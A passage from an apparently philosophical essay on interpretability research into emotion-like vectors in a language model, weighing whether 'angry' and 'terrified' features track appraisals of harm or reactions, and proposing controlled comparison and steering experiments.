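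This seems to support the reactive theory, on which a person first grasps that they have been wronged and is then angry about it, but the order of processing in the model makes that support less convincing. The emotion had largely settled by layer 10, while the appraisals became easiest to read towards the final layers. Tak and colleagues accept that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions in the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals instead. The model was also naming somebody else's emotion, so it may only have learned that people who blame others tend to be angry, which is a belief about the causes of anger rather than about when anger is correct.

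A clearer case of evaluation without reaction comes from Zhao and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a model's judgement of how harmful a request is and its tendency to refuse lie along separate directions. A model can therefore comply with a request while representing it as harmful, much as a vet can see that a dog is dangerous and walk up to it. The finding shows that a network can keep an evaluation apart from the response that usually goes with it. The reactive theory requires this, and a theory that fuses the two, like Cochrane's, would not lead us to expect it. The finding doesn't show that fear depends on an earlier grasp of danger, because refusing is an act and not an emotion.

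The "angry" vector might track either the model's judgement of harm or its refusal. In the conversation about young gamblers, it was stronger while the model listed the harms than while it refused, which suggests that it goes with the judgement. One transcript can't establish this, but a researcher who had directions for both judgement and refusal could measure how "angry" changes with each.

### Experiments still to do

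The published results come close to each of the four test cases for an "afraid" feature, but each lacks a comparison.

| Case | Closest published result | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful hiker, flooded river | "Terrified" rises when a cheerful user reports 8,000 mg | The same words where no worried reply will follow |
| Frightened man, house spider | A user says that AI systems make them nervous | A panicking user who has taken a safe dose |
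| Neighbour and bull | "Angry" is active at a plan to exploit young gamblers | "Afraid" on a danger to someone outside the conversation |
| Disk filling up | "Desperate" rises as a coding session uses up its tokens | A real limit against one in a story |

The second row has the biggest gap. The nervous user appears in a set of eight prompts designed so that the assistant's emotion should differ from the user's, and the model prepared a reply with a different emotional tone. But whether AI systems are dangerous is disputed, so we can't call the user's fear groundless, as we could a fear of a house spider.

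A better experiment would test both doses of Tylenol with a cheerful user and with a panicking one. Suppose the "terrified" reading is 0.2 for a cheerful user who took 1,000 mg and 1.0 for a cheerful user who took 8,000 mg. If the reading is also 0.2 for a panicking user who took the safe dose, the vector responds to danger. If it is 1.1, the vector also responds to the user's fear. If the reading is then 1.9 for a panicking user who took the dangerous dose, the two effects add up, with 0.8 from the danger and 0.9 from the panic. The label "terrified" would then be misleading, because the vector would be a mixture and about half of the increase would be unrelated to whether anyone is at risk.

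Even a vector that tracked the dose perfectly might have no effect on the model's behaviour. The steering experiments with the largest effects on behaviour used "desperate", "calm" and "angry", and no published experiment seems to have tested whether the fear vectors make the model protect anyone. One could subtract "terrified" while the model reads the cheerful message about 8,000 mg of Tylenol. If the model still tells the user to get medical help, but in a flatter tone, the warning doesn't depend on the vector. If it offers to help find more Tylenol but still answers correctly when asked whether 8,000 mg is safe, the vector connects a judgement of danger to a response, and the judgement is made elsewhere in the model. If it also starts to say that 8,000 mg is safe, the vector probably carries the information about danger, provided that the model can still answer questions about other drugs,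 which would rule out general damage.
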